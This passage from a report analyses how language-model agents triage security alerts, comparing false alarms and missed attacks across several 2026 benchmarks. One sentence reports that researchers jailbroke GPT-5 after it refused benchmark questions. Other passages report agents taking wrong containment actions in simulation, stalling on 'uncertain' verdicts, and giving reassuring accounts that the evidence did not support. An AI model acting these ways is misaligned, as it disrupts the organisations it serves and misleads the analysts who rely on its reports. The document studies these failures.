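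A comparison with human ratings is consistent with the original result, although it comes from a vendor promoting its own security model. NSFOCUS's *NSFGPT VS DeepSeek* includes 577 alerts that both people and an OpenAI model had rated. People rated 82 of them harmless and 326 slightly harmful, while the OpenAI model rated 2 harmless and 13 slightly harmful. The model rated 183 alerts severe, compared with 69 for the people.

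### Analysts' time and attention

Most of the models in the lab test took less than ten seconds and cost less than a cent per alert. The main burden of a false alarm is the time a person spends reading it. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), volunteers at an American university, many of them students, took 16 to 21 seconds per alarm, but they only had to read six facts about a pair of logins and press a button. Dropzone AI, which sells an AI analyst and so benefits from a high figure, puts a manual investigation at 30 to 40 minutes.

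Reviewing the 4,370 false escalations in the earlier example would take about 26 hours at 21 seconds each, or almost 2,200 hours at 30 minutes each, which is more than one analyst works in a year. Whether the SOC is worse off depends on how many alerts its analysts read before. If they read all 10,000, the model saves them more than half of the reading but misses 20 attacks. If they read only a few hundred, the model escalates more alerts than they can review.

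A queue like that delays the real cases in it. Suppose an SOC can review 100 escalated cases a day and receives 120. The backlog grows by 20 a day, so after ten days a new case waits two days, during which an intruder can work undisturbed. Real attacks also take a lot of time to investigate. Yang and colleagues found that investigations at the supercomputing center lasted 53 days on average after an attack, and that 65% of attacks needed more than one analyst. They also cite the data breach at the American retailer Target, where the SOC didn't act on alerts from its security tools. The case is often used to illustrate alert overload, but the missed alerts don't prove that false alarms were the reason.

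Security researchers say analysts have "alert fatigue" when too many similar alerts overwhelm them and make them slower, less accurate and more likely to miss a real attack. The university experiment tested part of this idea. The 51 participants included in the results each judged 50 "impossible travel" alarms, which flag logins to one account from two cities too far apart for someone to travel between them in the time between logins. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

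Median precision was 80% in the first group and 33% in the second. The difference is mostly a base-rate effect. The first group's average scores imply that its members escalated roughly 20% to 28% of the false alarms. People with the same habits would have a precision of 31% to 39% if given seven true alarms and 43 false ones, so the second group's 33% doesn't imply that its members were more careless.

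The difference in speed is better evidence of a change in behaviour. The second group took 21.4 seconds per alarm and the first took 15.6, although false alarms may simply take longer to judge, which the researchers didn't check. Recall didn't differ significantly, but with only seven true alarms per person in the second group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop. A one-hour session also can't reproduce months of shifts.

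Evidence about lost trust comes from other kinds of alarm. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* reviews laboratory studies in which operators learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and then responded to about that share of alarms. When they could not check an alarm, they tended to respond to all of them or none. If analysts treated a triage model this way and 1.8% of its escalations were real, they would ignore nearly everything it sent them, including real attacks. This is an extrapolation, since 1.8% is far below the lowest rate the studies covered, 25%.

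SOCs can also respond to false alarms by adding exceptions to their detection rules, so that a known backup program, for example, no longer triggers an alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of collections of detection rules, reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist. Each exception saves analysts some work but may hide an intruder whose activity resembles the activity it exempts.

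### When software acts on a false alarm

A false alarm does more harm if it triggers containment, which cuts off a suspected intruder by, for example, isolating a machine or locking an account. An employee with a locked account can't work until someone unlocks it, and everyone who depends on a server loses access to it while it is isolated.

Like Google's agent, Blackpoint Cyber's can trigger such actions without human approval. It contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts when its confidence is high, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). AI is likely to get more autonomy. In a survey cited in a sponsored Cybersecurity Dive article, *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), 91% of security practitioners planned to give it more in 2027.

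No public report seems to document an outage that an AI triage agent caused by containing the wrong thing. Companies have little reason to publish one, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that such outages are rare. The available measurements come from simulation. In *OpenSec* (2026), a model defends a simulated organisation during an incident. It reads evidence, some of it planted by the attacker, and can take containment actions. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026) gives results for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, over 40 episodes each. Depending on the model, 45% to 97.5% of episodes included at least one wrong containment action.

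Whenever a model acted, it identified the real threat. Its mistake was to shut down other things as well. An episode counts toward these percentages if it contains even one wrong action, so the share of actions that were wrong may be much lower. The episodes include a real threat and an adversary trying to mislead the defender, so the results don't show how often the same models would lock accounts when no attack is under way.

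### The break-even probability

How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on what a missed attack would cost. Let p be the probability that a case is a real attack, given the evidence so far. Let C_fp be the cost of escalating a harmless case and C_fn the cost of failing to escalate a real one. If correct decisions cost nothing extra, the expected costs of the two choices are

cost of escalating = (1 − p) × C_fp

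cost of not escalating = p × C_fn

Escalating is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn. Adding p × C_fp to both sides gives C_fp < p × (C_fp + C_fn), so the rule is to escalate when

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

C_fn covers only the harm that escalating would have prevented. If an intruder has already copied the customer database, escalating can't undo that, so the damage from the copying doesn't count toward C_fn.

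In a first example with invented figures, a review takes an analyst ten minutes and costs the company $10, while a missed attack does $100,000 of preventable harm. The threshold for review is then 10 / 100,010, or about 0.01%. At a base rate of 1%, an alert that the average SecAlertBench model flags has a 1.8% chance of being an attack, and an alert that it clears still has a 0.37% chance. Both are far above the threshold, so an SOC with enough analysts should review every alert, regardless of the model's verdict. By this standard, the escalations are justified even though 98% of them are harmless.

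The verdict does matter if attacks are rarer. At a base rate of 0.01%, a flagged alert has a 0.018% chance of being an attack, and a cleared alert has a 0.004% chance. The threshold lies between these two probabilities.

The result is sensitive to C_fn, which is hard to estimate and easy to inflate. If C_fn is set to $4.44 million, the average breach cost cited by Dropzone AI, the threshold falls to about two in a million, and almost no alert would be safe to close unread.

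Now suppose the agent can isolate the server that takes orders for an online shop, at a cost of $40,000 in lost sales. Otherwise the server keeps running for the twenty minutes an analyst needs to look at the case, so C_fn is only the extra harm an intruder would do in that time. If that is $10,000, the threshold is 40,000 / 50,000, or 80%. The flag's 1.8% easily justified a ten-minute review but is far too low to justify a shutdown. For a flag to reach 80% at a base rate of 1%, a model with the same recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.2%.

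Faster attackers lower this threshold. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports on guidance that the US government's cybersecurity agency issued in response to more widespread AI attacks. If an AI-driven intruder could do $160,000 of harm in the twenty minutes, the threshold for isolating the server would drop from 80% to 20%. The agency's call for speed makes sense on those numbers, but even at the lower threshold the false positive rate would have to be about 3%, and the SecAlertBench average is 44%.

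An SOC needs a probability to apply the rule, but many triage models give only a label such as "high" or "malicious". An SOC using one of these models would first have to measure how often each label is right on its own alerts.

### More cases than anyone can review

The rule treats each case as if reviewing it had no effect on the others. In the cheap-review example, following it means reading all 10,000 alerts, which takes almost 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. A team that doesn't have those hours must leave some worthwhile cases unread, so the true cost of a review is $10 plus the harm from whatever case the analyst could have opened instead. People who review the actions of AI agents have the same limit on their time.

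Suppose the team can review 500 cases, chosen at random from those a model sends. The average SecAlertBench model would send about 4,450 cases, including 80 attacks, and the team would find about nine of them. A model with DeepSeek-Reasoner's error rates from the lab test would send about 1,130 cases, including 56 attacks, and the team would find about 25. The second model misses more attacks, but the team would catch almost three times as many with it. The team would have to review more than about 3,100 cases to catch more attacks with the first model.

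Reviewing cases in random order also wastes time. If a review takes t minutes, the team can rank cases by p × C_fn / t, the expected harm prevented per minute, and work down the list until time runs out. Suppose an alert on one employee's laptop has a 2% chance of being an attack, with $50,000 at stake and a ten-minute review, which comes to $100 per minute. An alert on the server that handles every login in the company has only a 0.5% chance, but with $2 million at stake and a twenty-minute review, it comes to $500 per minute. The team should review the server alert first, even though the laptop is four times as likely to be under attack.

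Neither yes-or-no verdicts nor inflated priorities show a team which alerts to handle first. Olmo 3 put 153 of the 178 lab alerts in the top two priority levels, which gives an analyst little help in choosing among them. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) treats triage as a ranking problem. It scores each incident by its components, using a method adapted from search engines that accounts for how informative each component is across all incidents. It also provides expert priority labels for real incident queues, which are a better standard than a detection tool's severity levels.

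The amount at stake is often unknown. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites earlier reviews that describe severity alone as an inadequate basis for ranking alerts. Published scoring methods also use the machine's importance and the account's privileges and recent activity. The survey concludes that organisations without an inventory of their machines, or without this kind of account information about their users, are unlikely to gain much from advanced prioritisation.

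## Two tests in which models rarely accused harmless activity

In two other tests from 2026, some models almost never called harmless activity an attack, so overescalation is not inevitable in language models. In one test, GPT-5 made no such errors, although it had raised false alarms in AuditBench. In the other, the low false-alarm rate depends on how one counts the answer "uncertain".

### SIABench: alerts with the evidence attached

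*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABench, a benchmark in which four models judged 135 alerts, 55 from attacks and 80 harmless. The researchers cut recordings from two public collections of network traffic, TII-SSRC-23 and CIC-IDS2017, into pieces of about 10,000 packets (the small units in which networks carry data). They ran two common intrusion detection tools over the pieces with freely available rules, then labelled each alert by checking whether the traffic behind it belonged to an attack.

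The model receives the text of an alert and the matching traffic (a "capture"), and is told to decide whether the alert is a true or false positive. It writes down what to look for, runs a command on the capture, reads a summary of the output and chooses the next command, continuing until it reaches an answer or stops without one.

In the published example, the alert is for a port scan, in which someone tries many of a machine's numbered connection points to see which respond. The traffic runs from port 88 on one machine to port 49175 on another. Kerberos, a login service on Windows networks, normally uses port 88, so this could be a server answering a login request. The alert alone doesn't show which it is, but the capture probably does, since a scan appears there as connection attempts to many different ports.

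| Model | Attacks recognised (TII-SSRC-23) | Harmless alerts recognised (TII-SSRC-23) | Attacks recognised (CIC-IDS2017) | Harmless alerts recognised (CIC-IDS2017) | False positives in both sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 | 7 of 80 (9%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 80 (15%) |
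| GPT-4o mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 | 34 of 80 (43%) |

GPT-5 closed every harmless alert and missed only three of the 55 attacks, so it was not just closing every alert. GPT-4o mini did worse on both counts, with 34 false alarms and eight missed attacks.

A model can get all 80 harmless alerts right and still have a false positive rate high enough to matter, though. A model that wrongly flagged 3.7% of such alerts would get a perfect score about one time in 20. If GPT-5 had that 3.7% rate and 1% of alerts were real attacks, only about one in five of its escalations would be real. The 80 alerts also cover at most six kinds of harmless traffic, because TII-SSRC-23 has only six. GPT-5 also had a different prompt from the other models. It had rejected some of the benchmark's questions as violations of its usage policy, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets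 around a model's restrictions.

Tsegai and colleagues point out a more basic limit of SIABench. It gives the agent the relevant capture, so it doesn't test whether the agent could have found that evidence itself. A tier-1 analyst starts with an alert and a database of everything the organisation has logged.

The wording of the question may also have helped, since it mentions both possible answers. In another part of SIABench, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini which address was responsible for "the port scan activity", and it named the wrong machine. When they asked whether there was any evidence of a scan and, if so, from where, it counted connections per port and found the right one. Neutral wording can also make results worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a web address that an attacker had visited when the question implied that the visit had happened, but gave up when asked whether there had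 been a visit. These are single examples, which Jajodia and colleagues chose to illustrate the two effects.

### The Oslo workflow, step by step

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave their models much less to start with. Their alert read only "Suspicious behaviour". They invented it to represent the output of a detector that flags unusual traffic but can't identify what is unusual about it.

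The logs come from a public dataset and cover one web server during two 30-minute periods. In the first, an attacker scans the server, guesses passwords and tries to get in. In the second, no attack is under way. The alert is the same for both, so the models can't infer the answer from its text. Four small, cheap models each judged each period 100 times.

As a baseline, each model received only the alert and an overview of the network logs, listing the number of events, the most frequent types of alert and the busiest addresses. It could answer "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain". None of the 400 runs on the attack period ended in "malicious". Eilertsen and colleagues' table shows that 264 ended in "uncertain" and 136 in "benign", although they write that the models called the attacks benign. Gemma 3 27B, which answered "benign" every time in both periods, accounted for 100 of those 136.

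The full workflow adds an investigation:

1. A fixed query produces the same overview as in the baseline.
2. The model plans a search. It picks up to four ready-made database queries, such as one for the most frequent alert types, and may write one query of its own. It must also choose keywords for a search of the text logs, which record logins among other things.
3. Ordinary software checks the plan and runs it. It limits each database query to the 30-minute period and to at most five rows of results, and rejects any query that would change the data.
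4. A second call to the model condenses the results into a short summary with a confidence score. Its prompt forbids it to invent data.
5. A third call gives the verdict on the basis of the summary alone. It can also ask for more evidence, in which case steps 2 to 5 run a second and last time.

With this workflow, the models called the attack period "malicious" in 93% of runs on average. Typical evidence was a count of 286 failed logins for one user, "daryl", which the overview had not included.

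The baseline never received the failed logins, so the workflow changed both the evidence and the procedure. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* nevertheless attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model, given "the same data". Separating the two effects would require giving the search results to a single model call without the intermediate steps. The planning prompt also lists repeated login failures and scanning among the behaviours to look for, which closely matches the attack in the logs, so a different kind of attack might be harder to find.

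The published output also contains a minor example of a correct verdict with a weak account. It lists 127.0.0.1 as an indicator of compromise, a trace that responders can use to find the intruder elsewhere. But every computer uses that address for itself, so it does not show where the password guesses came from. The verdict call sees only the summary, so it cannot correct such a mistake.

### "Uncertain" as a hidden escalation

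For the harmless period, the workflow produced two "malicious" verdicts in 400 runs, or 0.5%. The last column of the table adds the "uncertain" verdicts, on the assumption that a person has to review them.

| Model | Attack runs: malicious / uncertain / benign | Harmless runs: malicious / uncertain / benign | Harmless runs sent to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 10 / 89 | 11% |
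| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 14 / 85 | 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 15 / 4 | 0 / 48 / 52 | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 100% |

GPT-5 mini neither accused nor cleared the harmless server in any run. In 98 of the 100 runs it asked for a second round of evidence, and it was still uncertain afterwards. An analyst would have had to review all 100 runs, the same number as if the model had escalated everything. Across all four models, 174 of the 400 harmless runs (44%) would have gone to an analyst.

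Eilertsen and colleagues defend this caution. They argue that avoiding wrong verdicts matters more than avoiding uncertain ones, because a model that handles only some alerts still saves analysts time, and closing a case that involves a real attack is worse than leaving it open.

The first half of that defence holds for some of the models. If the rates in the table applied to 10,000 alerts that included 100 attacks, analysts using Claude 3 Haiku would have to review about 1,190 cases, including all 100 attacks. They would have to review about 4,850 with Gemma and all 10,000 with GPT-5 mini. Reviewing everything can be the right policy when missing an attack is much worse than doing an extra review, but an SOC doesn't need a model for that. GPT-5 mini could still save time if its summaries shortened each review, but the study didn't measure this.

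The model's verdicts separate the two periods perfectly, so analysts could start with the "malicious" cases. They couldn't safely skip the rest, because in the baseline the same model called every attack run "uncertain" too.

The second half of the defence, the danger of closing real attacks, has better support. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's systems for two days and had Gemini models decide which alerts to close. Gemini 4 cut false alerts from 32.7 a day to 3.3, but left 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected (31%) without an open alert. A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, cut false alerts to 2.7 a day and left 17 attacks (44%) without one. Over the day and a half that Canale scored, Gemini 4 spared analysts about 44 false alerts. At the invented prices used earlier, $10 for a review and $100,000 for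 a missed attack, the avoided reviews would save $440 and the 12 missed attacks would cost $1.2 million.

Whether GPT-5 mini should have reached a verdict depends on what the evidence allowed. Sometimes a model keeps requesting evidence it doesn't need. *HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) tested small models on simulated alerts with eight possible causes. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, requested another search in every one of its 3,389 decisions, even when the running tally in its prompt gave one cause a probability above 99.9% and no searches were left. When the researchers had ordinary software end the investigation once a cause reached 80% and at least one current observation supported it, the share of cases with a correct, supported verdict rose from 0 to 92%.

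That remedy might not have worked in the Oslo study. Two of Liu and Wang's eight causes, an authorised security scan and a monitoring fault, are harmless, and a model can confirm either by finding the distinct trace it leaves in the records. The harmless period in the Oslo study has no such trace, because the researchers invented the alert and nothing in the logs set it off. A model could search the logs and find no sign of an attack, but it couldn't find the reason for the alert. The prompt also told it to answer "benign" only with high confidence, so "uncertain" was a defensible answer. The three models that often answered "benign" were treating a lack of evidence for an attack as evidence against one.

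### Why some tests find so many more false alarms

Several of the models also took part in the tests described earlier, so their false positive rates can be compared directly.

| Model | SIABench or Oslo | Earlier tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 80 alerts | 15 of 166 log chunks (9%) in AuditBench |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 of 100 runs; 100 of 100 if "uncertain" counts | 12 of 166 chunks (7%) in AuditBench; 50 of 166 (30%) if "medium" counts |
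| GPT-4o mini | 34 of 80 alerts (43%) | 73% of 74 alerts in the lab test by Rieger and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 12 of 80 alerts (15%) | 11% of the same 74 alerts |

The choice of model matters. The four models in SIABench judged the same 80 harmless alerts and made between 0 and 34 errors each. The models that Anand and colleagues tested differed even more widely on identical logs. But the model can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 made no errors in one test and 15 in the other.

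The error count also depends on how testers treat the middle verdict, "uncertain". This effect can be measured exactly by recounting the same answers, and in the Oslo study it changes the count from 2 to 174. It is harder to tell whether offering "uncertain" changes a model's behaviour. The models in *SecAlertBench* had little evidence and only two answers to choose from, and they raised many false alarms. The models in the Oslo baseline had similarly little evidence but could answer "uncertain", and none called anything malicious. Many of the false alarms in *SecAlertBench* could plausibly become "uncertain" if the models had that option. But the two tests used different alerts and models, so confirming this would require running the same alerts with and without the third answer.

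The studies only partly support the most natural explanation for the low rates, which is that the models had more evidence. In the Oslo study, extra evidence can't explain why the models so rarely accused the harmless server, because they never did so in the baseline either. The investigation did make them better at recognising the attack and, for Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3, at clearing the harmless period. In Canale's simulation, Gemini 4 let through more false alerts when it could look things up with tools (9.3 a day instead of 3.3), although it missed fewer attacks (9 instead of 12). GPT-4o mini had fewer false positives with SIABench's captures than in the lab test without them, but DeepSeek-Reasoner had slightly more.

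None of these studies varies the difficulty of the harmless cases while holding everything else fixed, so none can isolate the effect of that difficulty. AuditBench's harmless logs include a detector's false alarms and scripts with alarming names, whereas the Oslo study uses one quiet half-hour on one server. Its 400 harmless runs therefore show how consistent the models are, but very little about how they would handle other harmless activity.

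SIABench's harmless alerts came from real detection rules, but some may be easy because the alert text reveals the answer. Liu and Wang argue that a fair test of an investigation needs alerts that don't do this. In one public collection of Windows attack recordings, they found that a simple rule, which checked from the alert text whether the task or service belonged to Windows, was right for 44 of 46 alerts. Much of SIABench's harmless traffic is audio, video and text, while its attacks include password guessing and floods of requests meant to overload a server. The two kinds of traffic may set off rules with very different names. Running the four models on the alert text alone would show how much of GPT-5's perfect score depends on reading the captures.

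## ALERT-BENCH: agents that dismissed real attacks

In the lab test by Rieger and colleagues, GPT-4.1 flagged 30% of the harmless alerts. On ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026, it flagged only about 0.1% of the harmless alerts when it used the simplest of five methods. With that method, it also dismissed 91 of the 225 alerts that came from an attack, and it dismissed even more with the more elaborate methods.

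To build the benchmark, the researchers replayed four days of logs from a simulated company network in time order through Wazuh, a free SIEM whose detection rules produced the alerts. They drew a fixed sample of 1,247 alerts, of which 1,022 were harmless. Unlike in SIABench, the agent receives only the alert and must find everything else itself. It can look up other alerts by rule, machine or time, search for an address or user name, count alerts over a period, and look for unusual spikes. Then it escalates or dismisses the alert and gives a reason.

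### Five methods, one model

All five methods used GPT-4.1 and the same search tools. In Direct-Prompt, the model reads the alert, runs up to three searches and decides. In ReAct, it runs up to five searches and uses the result of each to choose the next. Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations independently and takes the majority verdict. In Self-Refine, the model investigates and decides, then criticises its own decision and may revise it. In Chain-of-Verification, it writes questions to check its decision, answers them and decides again.

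| Method | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct-Prompt | 91 (40%) | 1 | 0.74 |
| ReAct | 116 (52%) | 15 | 0.62 |
| Self-Consistency | 122 (54%) | 3 | 0.62 |
| Self-Refine | 115 (51%) | 65 | 0.55 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 (70%) | 69 | 0.37 |

Most of the false alarm counts can be calculated from the published scores. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of attack alerts caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. Direct-Prompt's recall of 0.596 means it caught 134 attack alerts and missed 91. Its F1 was 0.744, so 268 / (268 + FP + 91) = 0.744, which gives one false alarm.

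Direct-Prompt closed 40% of the attack alerts, but its precision is high. With these error rates and a base rate of 1%, about 86% of its escalations would be real attacks, compared with 6.3% for the best system in the lab test. An analyst who saw only the escalated cases would have good reason to trust the agent and would never see the attack alerts it had closed.

Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 tokens per alert, compared with about 5,000 for Direct-Prompt, but the extra computation didn't reduce missed attacks. Voting, as expected, reduced false alarms, from 15 with ReAct to 3 with Self-Consistency, but it didn't reduce missed attacks either.

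The methods missed different alerts. Only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five, so a rule that escalated an alert whenever any method did would have caught the other 199. It would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts. Its F1 would be 0.70, lower than Direct-Prompt's, but an SOC with time for the extra reviews should prefer it if missed attacks are expensive. The drawback is having to run all five methods on every alert.

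### Empty searches read as innocence

The agents dismissed real attacks far more often when their searches found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it retrieved no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned records. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

Converted to counts, these percentages show that the whole gap between the two methods comes from alerts for which they found no records. Each method dismissed 47 attack alerts after finding records. After finding none, Direct-Prompt dismissed another 44 and ReAct another 69. ReAct also ran longer investigations, so it had more chances to get an empty result. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches was empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results.

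An empty search result shows only that one query found nothing. Suppose an agent investigating "wipe_history", the scheduled task in the invented example, searches for activity by the user "administrator" around two in the morning and finds nothing. The task ran under SYSTEM, so that search could never have returned it. If the agent then writes that no related activity took place and closes the alert, its reassuring account goes beyond the evidence just as an invented break-in would.

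In these data, an empty search was almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. Across the five methods, agents closed 1,148 cases without having retrieved a record, and 211 of those (18.4%) were attack alerts. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so closing the same number of cases at random would have dismissed about as many attacks.

Empty searches correlate with dismissals but may not cause them. Some alerts may contain less suspicious text and also give the agent less to search for, which would produce the same pattern. Tsegai and colleagues use the harmless alerts as a control, where the dismissal rate changed by at most 2.8 percentage points with the search results. But the agents dismissed nearly all harmless alerts anyway, so that rate could not have risen much. A better test would give an agent the same alert twice, hide the matching records once, and compare the verdicts.

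Empty searches don't explain most of the failures either. Across the five methods, agents missed 602 attack alerts, and in 391 of those cases at least one search had returned something. Even perfect handling of empty results might not have prevented any of those 391 misses.

Agents did not search harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, even though a dismissal ends the investigation. For every method, the number of searches before a dismissal was within about 25% of the number before an escalation. Four of the five methods had fewer successful searches before dismissals, but this finding is partly circular, because agents that dismiss alerts after finding nothing will naturally have fewer successful searches before those dismissals.

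Agents outside security also misread empty results. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites research in which agents treated them as data. It also cites a finding that an explicit error message stopped agents from inventing answers when other kinds of tool failed. That remedy is hard to apply to a search tool, which can't know that it has missed something. (In ALERT-BENCH, the software recorded rejected queries separately, so the empty results were searches that ran properly and matched nothing.)

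*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents miss evidence in the logs, using 370 cases built from 56 reconstructed attacks. Eleven models investigated unverified leads and, on average, gathered sufficient evidence for only 44.3% of the attack steps that could have been established from the available logs. An agent that performs at this level has little basis for treating its failure to find something as proof that nothing happened.

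People also dismiss real attacks. On 22 March 2023, the security company SentinelOne began to see a spike in detections of the desktop app of 3CX, which makes software for business calls over the internet. The detections were correct, because hackers had inserted malicious code into the app. SentinelOne's software was blocking it because of its behaviour. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, moderators on 3CX's user forum appeared to dismiss the warnings as SentinelOne's error and told customers to contact SentinelOne.

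In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, said antivirus products often flagged apps like his, so the company didn't take the alert very seriously. It did upload the app to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus engines. None of them flagged it, "so we just left it at that", Galea said. About a week after the first detections, another security company, CrowdStrike, reported the attack.

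The check was a poor test of the suspicion. SentinelOne had detected what the app did when it ran, whereas antivirus engines that scan a file mainly recognise code resembling malware they already know. The attackers were using a previously undetected program for stealing information, so a clean result was likely whether or not the app was malicious.

### Second thoughts without new evidence

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both include a review that is supposed to catch mistakes. In both, the review did more harm than good.

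| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions repaired | 16 | 25 |
| Right decisions broken | 79 | 132 |
| Attack alerts caught, before and after review | 116 → 110 | 121 → 67 |
| False alarms, before and after review | 8 → 65 | 16 → 69 |
| F1, before and after review | 0.665 → 0.550 | 0.669 → 0.371 |

Of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, 74 came without any new record. The model had the same evidence as before and interpreted it differently.

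Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification each turned about 7% of the original dismissals into escalations, which caused the extra false alarms. But Chain-of-Verification also withdrew 79 of its 137 escalations (58%), compared with 22 of 124 (18%) for Self-Refine, so it ended up with many more missed attacks and slightly more false alarms. This complicates Tsegai and colleagues' description of the two reviews as moving errors in different directions, with Self-Refine mostly turning dismissals into escalations and Chain-of-Verification withdrawing many escalations. One possible reason Chain-of-Verification withdrew more is that its checking questions called for corroboration that the searches didn't supply, but the published results don't establish this.

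Some of the damage is a base-rate effect, because Self-Refine had 1,130 right decisions and only 117 wrong ones before its review. A reviewer that reversed decisions at random would overturn almost ten right ones for every wrong one it corrected, while Self-Refine overturned about five. To leave accuracy unchanged, a review has to be nearly ten times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one.

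That can't explain the results on attack alerts, where Self-Refine's first decisions were split almost evenly, with 116 right and 109 wrong. Its review still lost six more correct detections than it gained. Chain-of-Verification started from a similar split and lost 54.

Researchers had found weaknesses in self-review before. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites work on a "self-correction blind spot", in which models fail to fix errors in their own output but fix identical errors that appear to be someone else's. This might explain why 101 of Self-Refine's 117 original errors survived the review, but not why there were 79 new ones. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) describes other problems that could explain the new errors, including models that waver between answers and prompts that bias the revision. A model asked to criticise a sound decision may produce a criticism and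 then act on it. The paper also argues that the value of self-correction varies by task, so these results don't prove that self-review fails everywhere.

### A rule that beats all five methods

Two of Wazuh's rules, which fire when a web server answers requests with an error, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH and none of the harmless ones. A program that just escalated every alert from these two rules and closed all others would miss five attack alerts and raise no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.99.

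The shortcut can't replace a triage agent, because nobody could have chosen its rules without seeing the answers, and they would do badly on a network where ordinary visitors follow broken links. But it does show that nearly all the attack alerts are of one kind. They come from software that tried long lists of web addresses to find hidden directories or weak points in WordPress, a program for running websites. The published miss rates mostly measure how GPT-4.1 treats a failed web request, and they could be much higher or lower for stolen passwords or data theft.

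The harmless alerts also vary little. Three rules produced 96% of them, and the largest group is 433 alerts for successful email logins. The lab test by Rieger and colleagues deliberately included harmless actions that looked suspicious, which may be why GPT-4.1 raised so many more false alarms in that test.

Ranking methods that need no hindsight make a fairer comparison. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ranked alerts from the same recording without a language model. They scored each ranking by the chance that it placed a random attack alert above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Sorting Wazuh's alerts by the severity that each rule's author had assigned scored 0.99. Ranking alerts by how many the same machine had produced within about a minute scored 1.00, because scanning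 sets off bursts of alerts. GPT-4.1 had a tool that counts alerts over a chosen period, so it could probably have found the telling evidence for most of the attacks it missed with one search.

With a ranking, the SOC must still decide how far down the list to read, so these scores aren't directly comparable with F1. But they make it hard to justify using 33,000 tokens per alert on this kind of data. Uetz and colleagues' full method, which combines five such signals, processed 413 alerts a second on one thread of a desktop computer. They argue that researchers should test language models against it.

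The same recording also has alerts from Suricata, a tool that inspects network traffic. These are harder to sort, with only 44 attack alerts among 9,186. Sorting all of them by severity scored 0.81. The combined method, with settings chosen on other datasets, placed 43 of the 44 in the top tenth of the list. Only three of ALERT-BENCH's attack alerts come from Suricata's rule for encrypted connections, so the benchmark barely tests whether an agent could do as well.

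The miss rate also doesn't measure missed break-ins. All 225 attack alerts come from a single campaign. Direct-Prompt escalated 134 of them, and even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67. An analyst who opened a few of the escalated alerts would have found the scanner and could have traced what it did next. Under Yang and colleagues' definitions, a scan that leads to no compromise is only an attack attempt. The alerts from other stages of the campaign matter more, but there are only five, three for scans of network services and two for an intruder gaining higher privileges. Each of the five methods missed at least two of these alerts, but five alerts are too few to support a miss rate for the serious steps of an attack.

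The study ran each method once, on a model from April 2025, and newer agents may miss much less. *LEGION* (2026) tests investigations that start from sparse signals amid misleading noise. Frontier agents reported 91% to 96% of the attack findings, but 28% to 39% of the indicators of compromise they listed were wrong. Recall was 5 to 10 points lower for campaigns lasting several days than for attacks that required linking different log sources.

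The prompts may also explain some of the missed attacks in ALERT-BENCH. The paper doesn't include the prompts for the five methods, so readers can't tell whether they contained a warning about empty searches. The prompt for the first agent in AIDA, the researchers' own system, does contain one. Working alone, that agent caught 50 of 54 attack alerts in a smaller sample.

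## Confirming a suspicion before it is escalated

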